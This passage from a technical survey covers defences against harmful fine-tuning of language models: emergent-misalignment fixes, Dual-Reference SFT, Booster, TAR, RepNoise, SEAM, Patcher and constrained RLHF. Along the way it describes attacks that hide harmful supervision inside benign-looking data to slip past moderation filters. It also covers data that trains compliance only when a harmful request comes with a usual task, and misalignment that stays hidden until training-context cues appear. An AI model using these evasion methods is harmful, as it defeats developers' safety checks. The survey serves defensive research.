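$$s(d)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{safe}}(d)}{L_{\text{safe}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

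where $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is now the loss of the original model on that example, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the original model but not to a misaligned one. They removed refusals from the selected examples, because these had led the model to give incoherent answers to general questions. In the results below, the added examples amounted to 5% of the customer's data.

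The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions in the area it had been trained on, averaged over the four datasets. The last two columns give accuracy on two harmless tasks, arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped and question answering in Faroese.

| Intervention | Broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese questions |
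|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

Selected interleaving was the only intervention that nearly eliminated broad misalignment while leaving both the narrow behaviour and the harmless tasks intact. It reduced misalignment after training on insecure code even though none of the misaligned models used for the selection had been trained on code. The persona vector reduced broad misalignment slightly more but also suppressed the narrow behaviour. In a small test with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 91% to 38% with the persona vector,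 while interleaving did no harm.

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. The original model assigns the correct answers very low probability, so the penalty blocks the changes that the task requires. It caused no such problem with Faroese, so it is unclear how often it would hinder real customers. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

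These interventions may also hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after fixes such as inoculation prompts or later training on harmless data, models can behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the training context. Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment with 24 general questions, which could miss this behaviour. They also cite evidence that misalignment returns after a small amount of further training without the KL penalty.

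### When harmful supervision hides in harmless-looking data

Filtering out every overtly harmful example would still not fully protect a model, since Qi and colleagues' results show that data without any such examples can weaken refusals. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, showed that harmless-looking data can introduce harmful behaviour through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without triggering its detection systems.

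Even overtly harmful text can escape a filter if it makes up only part of a training example, because the filter scores the example as a whole and the harmless part improves the score. An and colleagues found that two moderation models blocked far fewer harmful examples when ordinary mathematics questions surrounded the harmful content. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also discard useful training data. An and colleagues did not test Antibody or the Bayesian Data Scheduler, but both should face a similar problem, since each assigns a single weight to a whole example. Constrained SFT has a different weakness here, because it mainly protects the start of the answer and the harmful part can come later.

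Their reply is Dual-Reference SFT, which decides token by token how much the model may learn. It uses two fixed reference models, a safety-trained one ($\pi_p$) and a copy that they have deliberately trained on harmful data ($\pi_n$). The two give similar probabilities to harmless text, but the harmful copy makes harmful text much more likely. The loss for each token is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_p}-\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_n}\right]\right), \qquad \eta = 1-4\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_p}{\pi_p+\pi_n},\,\frac12\right)$$

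where every $\pi$ is a probability of that token given the text before it. An and colleagues use a very small $\beta$ (0.001), which makes the result simple. The update for each token is approximately the ordinary SFT update multiplied by

$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{2\pi_p}{\pi_p+\pi_n}\right)$$

If the two reference models give a token the same probability, the multiplier is 1 and the model being fine-tuned learns from it as usual. If the harmful copy gives the token 99 times the probability, the multiplier is 0.02 and the model learns almost nothing from it. Harmless tokens in the same example keep their full effect.

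The next table shows results for training examples that each combined mathematics with harmful content. The first figure is the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked), and the second is accuracy in mathematics.

| Training method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 42.2% / 40.6% | 81.2% / 76.1% | 91.5% / 63.4% |
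| Lisa | 22.7% / 31.0% | 57.7% / 73.9% | 72.8% / 63.0% |
| Constrained SFT | 20.3% / 37.4% | 51.8% / 74.8% | 51.8% / 62.1% |
| Dual-Reference SFT | 1.3% / 38.1% | 33.3% / 74.4% | 42.0% / 64.5% |

Dual-Reference SFT did best on all three models with little loss of accuracy, but it came close to solving the problem only on Llama-2. It was even less effective when the ordinary material consisted of dialogue summaries, with an attack success rate of 75.4% on Gemma-3. On wholly harmful examples from the same source, the rate was below 4% for every model. Hidden supervision is therefore harder to defend against, even for a method designed to deal with it.

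An and colleagues also tested data that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests only when they accompany the customer's usual kind of task. The trained models almost always refused harmful requests made on their own, so they would have passed an ordinary safety check. When the requests accompanied such a task, the attack success rate against Llama-2 was 85.5% after ordinary SFT and 26.3% after Dual-Reference SFT.

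Dual-Reference SFT depends on what its harmful reference model has learned. If an attacker uses a kind of harm that this model has not learned, the two reference models will agree and the method will treat the harmful tokens as harmless. It should also fail on data like that used by Davies and colleagues, because it has nothing to suppress if neither reference model flags any token as harmful.

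## How do implicit defences make a model hard to train towards harm?

An implicit defence acts only through the weights from which harmful fine-tuning starts. Harmful fine-tuning lowers the *harmful loss* $L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$, the SFT loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. At each step the optimiser computes the *gradient* $\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The defender can't alter this loss, but can look for starting weights from which lowering it is slow or ruins the model. Finding them takes extra training before release, usually with a few thousand harmful examples of the defender's own.

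### Training against simulated harm

Vaccine (2024) builds on the observation that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations on prompts it has learned to refuse. During safety training, Vaccine repeatedly searches for the small change to those activations that most weakens refusals, then adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses under that change. It trains only on refusals, so it needs no harmful answers.

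Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, suspected that refusals alone were not enough. Booster, their follow-up to Vaccine, also uses harmful answers to simulate one step of an attack:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

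$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the SFT loss on refusals, as before, and $\alpha$ is the length of the simulated step. The bracket measures how much an attacker would gain from that step. If the step would reduce the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the bracket is 0.4, and with the default $\lambda=5$ it adds 2.0 to the total. Training shrinks the bracket, so the weights end up where a harmful step reduces the harmful loss very little. Computing the exact gradient of this penalty requires second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for a large model, so Huang and colleagues use an approximation. Safety training still took more than three times as long with Booster as without it.

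They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a mix of film reviews and harmful data. The table shows the harmful score after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the data | Refusal training only | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

With 10% harmful data, Booster reduced the harmful score from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen-2-7B. When the customer's data consisted of open-ended instructions, the score fell only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

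Booster slows harmful training but does not stop it, which the *Immunization* paper calls weak resistance. With 2,500 examples instead of 1,000, and the same 10% harmful share, the harmful score on Llama-2 reached 50.9% with Booster and 75.3% without it. A Booster model's harmful loss starts lower than that of an ordinary safety-trained model, then falls more slowly.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Fifty harmful examples were enough to build the defence, but with 20 the harmful score was 54.0%. A simulated step five times longer than the default raised the score to 72.4%, far higher than with no defence.

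TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates whole attacks instead of single steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training, and then solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

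where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when those attacked weights are still safe. The training has an inner and an outer loop:

1. In the inner loop, fine-tune copies of the current model on harmful data, for 64 steps each.
2. In the outer loop, compute the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the attacked copies and apply it to the original model.
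3. In the same update, lower $L_{\text{retain}}$, which combines the loss on ordinary text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

Step 2 uses the gradient at the attacked weights to approximate the gradient at the original ones. Differentiating through all 64 steps of training would take far too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights.

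Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that makes the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible, which eventually blocked the simulated attack along its whole length, than with the more obvious choice, the negative of the harmful loss. The negative loss rewards the defender when the attacker does badly, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Huang and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to maximise the harmful loss after a simulated step. Their model collapsed into repeating a single word, so Booster penalises the fall in the loss instead.

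Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly as a way to keep hazardous knowledge out of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the model for 750 outer steps, then subjected it to up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and some used LoRA-style methods. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. LLMU, the strongest competing method, trains a model to unlearn a subject.

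| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | LLMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These results were remarkable for 2024, although TAR lowered the model's score on general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 points. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model (61.7% according to the paper's text) and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama-3 model.

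TAR was also less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and against some learning rates not used in its training. Rosati and colleagues' result for TAR at a tenfold higher learning rate fits this pattern.

### Removing what harmful training could build on

A model that has learned to refuse still represents harmful text in detail, and fine-tuning can reconnect that information to its answers. RepNoise, the defence from *Representation Noising*, tries to remove the information itself. Its loss has three parts:

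$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ord}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}),\,\epsilon\big)-\beta\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{ord}}$ is the loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's ordinary abilities. In the second part, $h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}})$ is the model's activations on harmful text and $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing samples from each, so lowering it makes the activations look more like noise. The last part makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, and RepNoise applies it at every layer so that no layer keeps the information needed to predict them.

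The noise is not enough by itself. RepNoise removed harmful information less effectively without the layer-by-layer version. Extra passes over the same defence data did not help either, and produced a model that was easy to attack. The number of different examples had a large effect on the quality of the defence.

RepNoise did poorly when developers of rival methods tested it. In Huang and colleagues' test with 10% harmful data, it reduced the harmful score only from 33.7% to 32.1%. In Tamirisa and colleagues' test of refusals, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against a Llama-2 model that had been defended with RepNoise and then attacked by fine-tuning.

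*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation, based on the gradients of a RepNoise model, for why an attacker with more data or a higher learning rate could still make progress. On harmful text, the gradients of individual batches pointed in scattered directions, as one would expect if the activations were noise. But the scatter averaged out over many batches, and the combined gradient still resembled the one for harmless text.

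### Making harmful training damage the model

An attacker who eventually succeeds against Booster or RepNoise gets a working harmful model. Wang and colleagues designed SEAM to prevent this by making harmful training also destroy the model's general abilities. SEAM builds on the *self-destructing model* that Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2023, which remains easy to train for harmless tasks but not for harmful ones.

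Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_{\text{ord}}$ the gradient of the harmless loss $L_{\text{ord}}$. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful gradient, the harmless loss becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{ord}}(\theta-\eta\, g_{\text{harm}})\approx L_{\text{ord}}(\theta)-\eta\; g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{ord}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step improves the model's ordinary abilities too. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the step makes those abilities worse.

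Take a model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, both currently 0, and suppose that

$$L_{\text{harm}}=(u-3)^2+(v-4)^2,\qquad L_{\text{ord}}=(u+0.6)^2+(v+0.8)^2$$

The harmful loss is 25 and the harmless loss is 1, so the model is good at harmless tasks and bad at harmful ones. The gradients $g_{\text{harm}}=(-6,-8)$ and $g_{\text{ord}}=(1.2,\,1.6)$ point in opposite directions. With $\eta=0.05$, one step of harmful training moves the weights to $(0.3,\,0.4)$. The harmful loss falls to 20.25, as the attacker wants, but the harmless loss rises to 2.25. If the attacker continues until the harmful loss reaches zero, at $(3,4)$, the harmless loss will be 36.

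If the harmless loss had been $(u-0.6)^2+(v-0.8)^2$, the two gradients would have pointed the same way, and the first step would have lowered that loss from 1 to 0.25.

SEAM looks for weights where the gradients are opposed. Its full loss is

$$\min_\theta\; -L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\beta\,\frac{g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{ord}}}{\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ord}}\rVert}$$

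The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The first term makes the model worse at harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model in the process. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of this term to keep it from ruining the model during the defence. The middle term teaches the model to refuse. Without it, the model's general abilities fell almost to chance level before any attack.

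Lowering the cosine requires second derivatives again. SEAM estimates their effect by shifting the weights slightly, recomputing the gradients and measuring how they changed.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for 500 steps with 4,000 harmful examples, matching refusals and 4,000 ordinary instructions. They then attacked it with 1,000 other harmful examples over 250 steps. In each cell below, the first figure is the average harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, that a classifier gave the model's answers, and the second is average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

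| Learning rate of the attack | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 / 51.6% | 5.0 / 50.8% |
| Lowest | 47.3 / 51.7% | 2.6 / 47.9% |
| 2.5 times the lowest | 77.5 / 50.6% | 3.1 / 42.7% |
| 4 times | 80.4 / 49.7% | 5.5 / 39.3% |
| 5 times | 78.8 / 49.8% | 0.2 / 25.8% |
| 10 times | 79.5 / 50.2% | 0.0 / 26.6% |

Gentle attacks left the model safe and mostly intact, and the two strongest made it output disconnected words. The model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged general ability, which confirms that this term causes the self-destruction.

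In this evaluation, an attack counts as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while general ability stays above 30%. No attack succeeded in the main tests on Llama-2, including attacks with LoRA, more data or a different optimiser. However, one of the five attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, with a harmfulness of 12.6 and an ability of 35.5%, as did one on Llama-3.2-3B, with 17.5 and 40.4%. Both harmfulness scores were still well below the score of about 78 without the defence.

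The trap has a possible way out. If the gradients are exactly opposed, as in the two-weight example, every small step that lowers the harmful loss must raise the harmless loss. At any other angle, there is some direction that lowers both. An attacker could look for it by training on harmful and harmless data together. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- When they added a term for ordinary instructions to the attack's loss, harmfulness reached at most 9.4 with SEAM, compared with 65.7 for an undefended model under the same attack.
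- When they mixed 20% harmful data into ordinary instructions, it reached 9.5 with SEAM and 76.6 without.

General ability hardly changed in the second test, so the defence held there without self-destruction. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack designed to teach the model one harmful skill while preserving its other abilities would do better. They also did not test models larger than 8 billion parameters.

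Two other methods from 2025 induce collapse differently. Like Booster, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, but it trains the model so that after such a step it would produce the same fixed token repeatedly. SDD aims to make high-quality answers less likely as harmful fine-tuning proceeds, so an attacker might overcome the model's refusals but would get poor answers. Token Buncher applies the self-destruction principle to harmful reinforcement learning.

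### Does a stronger simulation buy more resistance?

Booster simulates one step of an attack and TAR simulates 64, while real attackers may take thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces Patcher, a method that makes longer simulations affordable. TAR runs new attacks for every update of the defended model. Patcher runs one attack and reuses the result many times:

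1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, and record the total change in its weights as an *attack vector* $\delta$.
2. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse both with and without that change:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

3. Repeat the cycle, 15 times in all, with a new attack vector each time.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to simulate longer attacks. Suppose the real attack takes $T_{\text{test}}$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ and the simulated one takes $T_{\text{train}}$, which is no larger. The defence would ideally follow the gradient of the refusal loss after the real attack, but it can only use the gradient after the simulated one. Relative to the size of the ideal gradient, the error is at most about

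$$\eta\,\big[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful loss and the refusal loss change as the weights move, and $G$ bounds the ratio of the harmful gradient's size to the refusal gradient's size. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term remains even if the two attacks are equally long, because Patcher, like TAR, treats the attack as a fixed displacement. Reusing an attack vector adds an error proportional to $\eta^2$, which is small when the learning rate is low.

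In practice, Patcher gave little protection with 50 simulated attack steps and improved quickly as the number rose to 300, after which the gains diminished. The researchers suggest that longer simulated attacks on the defender's data may drift away from the path that an attack using different data would take. Replacing the attack vector more often also helped. The attack success rate on one benchmark was 18.2% when Patcher replaced the vector every 1,000 steps and 8.8% when it did so every 200.

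The main tests trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. This training changed all of the model's weights, unlike Huang and colleagues' attacks. Patcher's simulated attacks used data from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model fully carried out, averaged over three benchmarks.

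| Safety training | Attack with BeaverTails data | Attack with PKU-SafeRLHF data | Attack with Toxic-DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 51.1% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 65.1% | 63.9% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| TAR | 88.1% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| Patcher | 20.9% | 34.6% | 48.1% |

The older methods did worse than ordinary refusal training. The comparison may be unfair to TAR, because TAR normally starts from a model that already refuses, and the models in this study had no earlier safety training. Patcher also helped on larger models. On Llama-3-8B, an attack with BeaverTails data succeeded 46% of the time on average with Patcher, compared with 77% with refusal training alone.

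The size of Patcher's advantage depends on which model judges the answers. The table's figures use Qwen3-Max as the judge. With four other models as judges, the success rate of the BeaverTails attack was between 13.5% and 21.6% with refusal training alone, and between 10.2% and 16.9% with Patcher. Patcher therefore reduced the rate by roughly a quarter under these judges, compared with more than half under Qwen3-Max. Patcher ranked first under all five judges.

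Training against changes in the weights also made the model harder to jailbreak. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded 15.0% of the time against Patcher, 53.5% against refusal training alone, and 85.0% against Vaccine. Vaccine would therefore fail Rosati and colleagues' stability condition in this test.

### When the real training differs from the simulation

All of these methods assume that harmful training will resemble what the defender prepared for. A change in the data alone can make a defence much less effective. In the table above, Patcher cut the success rate by more than half when the attacker's data came from the same collection as the defender's, but by only about a sixth when it came from Toxic-DPO.

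Wang and colleagues tested the same assumption by building SEAM with seven of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails and attacking it with the other seven. Stronger attacks still destroyed the model, but the weakest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7 and left general ability at 49.7%, so that attack succeeded by their own standard. The same attack raised an undefended model's harmfulness to 27.1.

An attack's success also depends on its training settings. The average success rate against Patcher ranged from 4.0% to 44.9% depending on the attacker's optimiser, and it exceeded 60% in a LoRA attack with a higher learning rate than the simulation used. Li and colleagues suggest that defences applied during safety training may share a limit against attackers who adapt to them, since RepNoise and the methods that train against disturbances both weaken as attacks intensify.

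One answer is to simulate a wider range of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues repaired particular weaknesses in TAR this way, and Patcher proposes adding other optimisers and learning rates. But attackers can choose their method after the weights are published, and a developer who discovers a gap then can repair the next model but not the copies people have already downloaded.

The simulated attacks in Booster, TAR and Patcher also all use SFT. A DPO attack on Patcher's model, using pairs that ranked harmful answers above refusals, raised the success rate above 40%. The probability the model assigned to refusals had stayed high during simulated SFT attacks, but it dropped sharply after about 500 steps of DPO. The Patcher paper concludes that DPO and SFT push a model towards compliance along different directions in weight space, and Patcher had trained only against SFT's directions.

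## How can a safety constraint be built into RLHF?

The defences above were mostly built for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RLHF scores the policy's own answers during training, so a defender who controls the process can also score each answer for harm as well as helpfulness, and train the policy to maximise reward while keeping harm below a set limit.

### Maximising reward under a limit on harm

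Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process*, with states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The policy should maximize reward while keeping every expected cost within its limit.

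Reward models normally score only complete answers, so one can treat a whole answer as a single action. With one cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d$$

where $c(x,y)$ is a cost model's score for how harmful the answer is, and $d$ is the limit. Both expectations are averages over the training prompts and the policy's own answers. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to conversations with no fixed end, where costs build up over many turns.

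A hard limit is awkward for gradient-based training, so the usual approach is to turn it into a price. Write $J(\theta)$ for the objective without the limit. The *Lagrangian* form of the problem is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\theta)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\big)$$

$\lambda$ is the *multiplier*. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ can make the expression arbitrarily low, so that policy can't be the best. If a policy respects the limit, either the minimum is at $\lambda=0$ or the bracket is zero, so only $J(\theta)$ remains.

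For any fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary RLHF with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The best policy therefore has the form that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the expected cost of this policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases. Finding the right multiplier is therefore a one-dimensional search. If the policy meets the limit without any penalty, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise it is the value at which expected cost equals $d$. A simple rule for finding it during training is

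$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d)\big)$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. The multiplier rises while the policy is too harmful and falls when it is safer than it needs to be.

The theory requires at least one policy to be strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). It also assumes that the policy can take any form, which a neural network trained in small steps only approximates.

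### A worked example

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

Without a constraint, the safe answer has weight $0.9\times e^0=0.9$ and the unsafe one has weight $0.1\times e^2\approx 0.739$. The unsafe answer's probability is then $0.739/1.639$, or 45%. The next table shows what happens as the multiplier rises.

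| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Probability of the unsafe answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 2.75 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.03 |

At $\lambda=2$ the penalty exactly cancels the reward for the unsafe answer, and the policy returns to the reference model's 10% rate of unsafe answers. A limit of $d=0.05$ requires a multiplier of about 2.75, which cuts the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.10. The reward falls this far because only the unsafe answer earns any. On most real prompts, a safe answer can also be helpful.

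A stronger KL penalty could not have met this limit. The unsafe answer has a probability of almost 100% with $\beta=0.1$ and 12% with $\beta=10$, and even an infinitely strong penalty would only lower it to the reference model's 10%. The KL penalty does not depend on which answers are harmful, so it is not a safety constraint on its own.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this constrained approach to language models. Training started from Alpaca-7B, which follows instructions but gives harmful answers about half the time on the paper's test prompts, and ran for three rounds.

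In each round, annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer can be rated more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. With a single preference label, annotators would have to decide how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. They also agreed with one another more often when the labels were separate, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

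The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_1\,c(x,y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_2\,c(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. It depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would not change it. With this term alone, a limit on the average cost would therefore be meaningless. The second term fixes the zero point by pushing the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

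In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy answers prompts and both models score the answers. Dai and colleagues update the policy on a combination of reward and cost, then update the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-d)$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a running average of recent costs. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. With their later setting of $\alpha=0.04$ and a multiplier of 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 8% per update.

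The size of the change also depends on $\lambda$, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero recovers slowly. At the same excess cost, it would take more than 1,200 updates to rise from 0.01 to 1. If harmful prompts were rare early in training and common later, the constraint would tighten late.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to human annotators. Human ratings of helpfulness also improved. The prompts changed too, because from the second round onwards researchers added ones that had elicited harmful answers from the current model.

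Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier that changes during training with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high fixed values improved one objective but worsened the other, and moderate values still did worse than Safe RLHF on both objectives taken together.

The constraint is only as reliable as the cost model, which correctly classified about 85% of answers as safe or unsafe in the second and third rounds. The experiments also made an unsafe model safer, which is a different task from keeping a safe model safe during later training. The method protects only against mistakes by a developer who wants a safe model. Dai and colleagues warn that a bad actor could use their published data to train a model with the objectives reversed.

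### What an average can hide

Dai and colleagues first set the goal that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of zero or less. They optimised a looser goal, a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer.

An average limit can fail when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose only 1 training prompt in 100 is like the one in the worked example, and the other 99 have zero cost. Without a penalty, the policy gives the unsafe answer to that prompt 45% of the time, but the average cost is only $0.45/100=0.0045$, well below the limit of 0.05. Because the limit is already met, the multiplier goes to zero and training gives the same result as it would with no constraint.

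A CMDP can have several limits, so a developer could set a separate one for harmful prompts. With a limit of 0.05 on those prompts alone, the multiplier would rise to 2.75 again. This works only for prompts the developer can recognise as harmful.

Costs below zero cause a related problem, because very cautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". For example, if a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe.

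Peng and colleagues tested this with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it with a limit on average cost made it no safer. Their alternative, RePO, replaces the cost with its positive part, $\max(0,c)$, and aims for an average of zero. Safe answers can then no longer offset unsafe ones, and the multiplier is pushed up as long as any answer is unsafe. In the same test, RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. In principle, it also addresses the problem of rare prompts, because an average of 0.0045 is still above zero.

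Another option is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the requirement that, at every quantile, the policy's cost be no higher than the reference model's. In the rare-prompt example, the unconstrained policy would fail this requirement because it gives an unsafe answer 0.45% of the time overall, compared with 0.1% for the reference model.

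Their method, RAD, relaxes this requirement to make it trainable:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\;Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$ and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The integral counts the quantiles at which the policy is safer than the reference model and ignores those at which it is worse. A policy could therefore pass by making ordinary answers milder while its worst answers became more harmful. A developer can give the highest costs more weight, which reduces this risk. RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on prompts from a different source, with similar helpfulness.

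### Guarantees on the average

HC-RLHF deals with the possibility that the average itself is wrong. Training can only estimate expected cost from a sample of answers, and a policy may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a safety margin during training and a test afterwards:

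1. Set aside some prompts for the test.
2. Train on the rest with a pessimistic limit, $\bar c+K s\le d$, where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs. The margin $K$ is larger when the samples are smaller or the developer wants more confidence.
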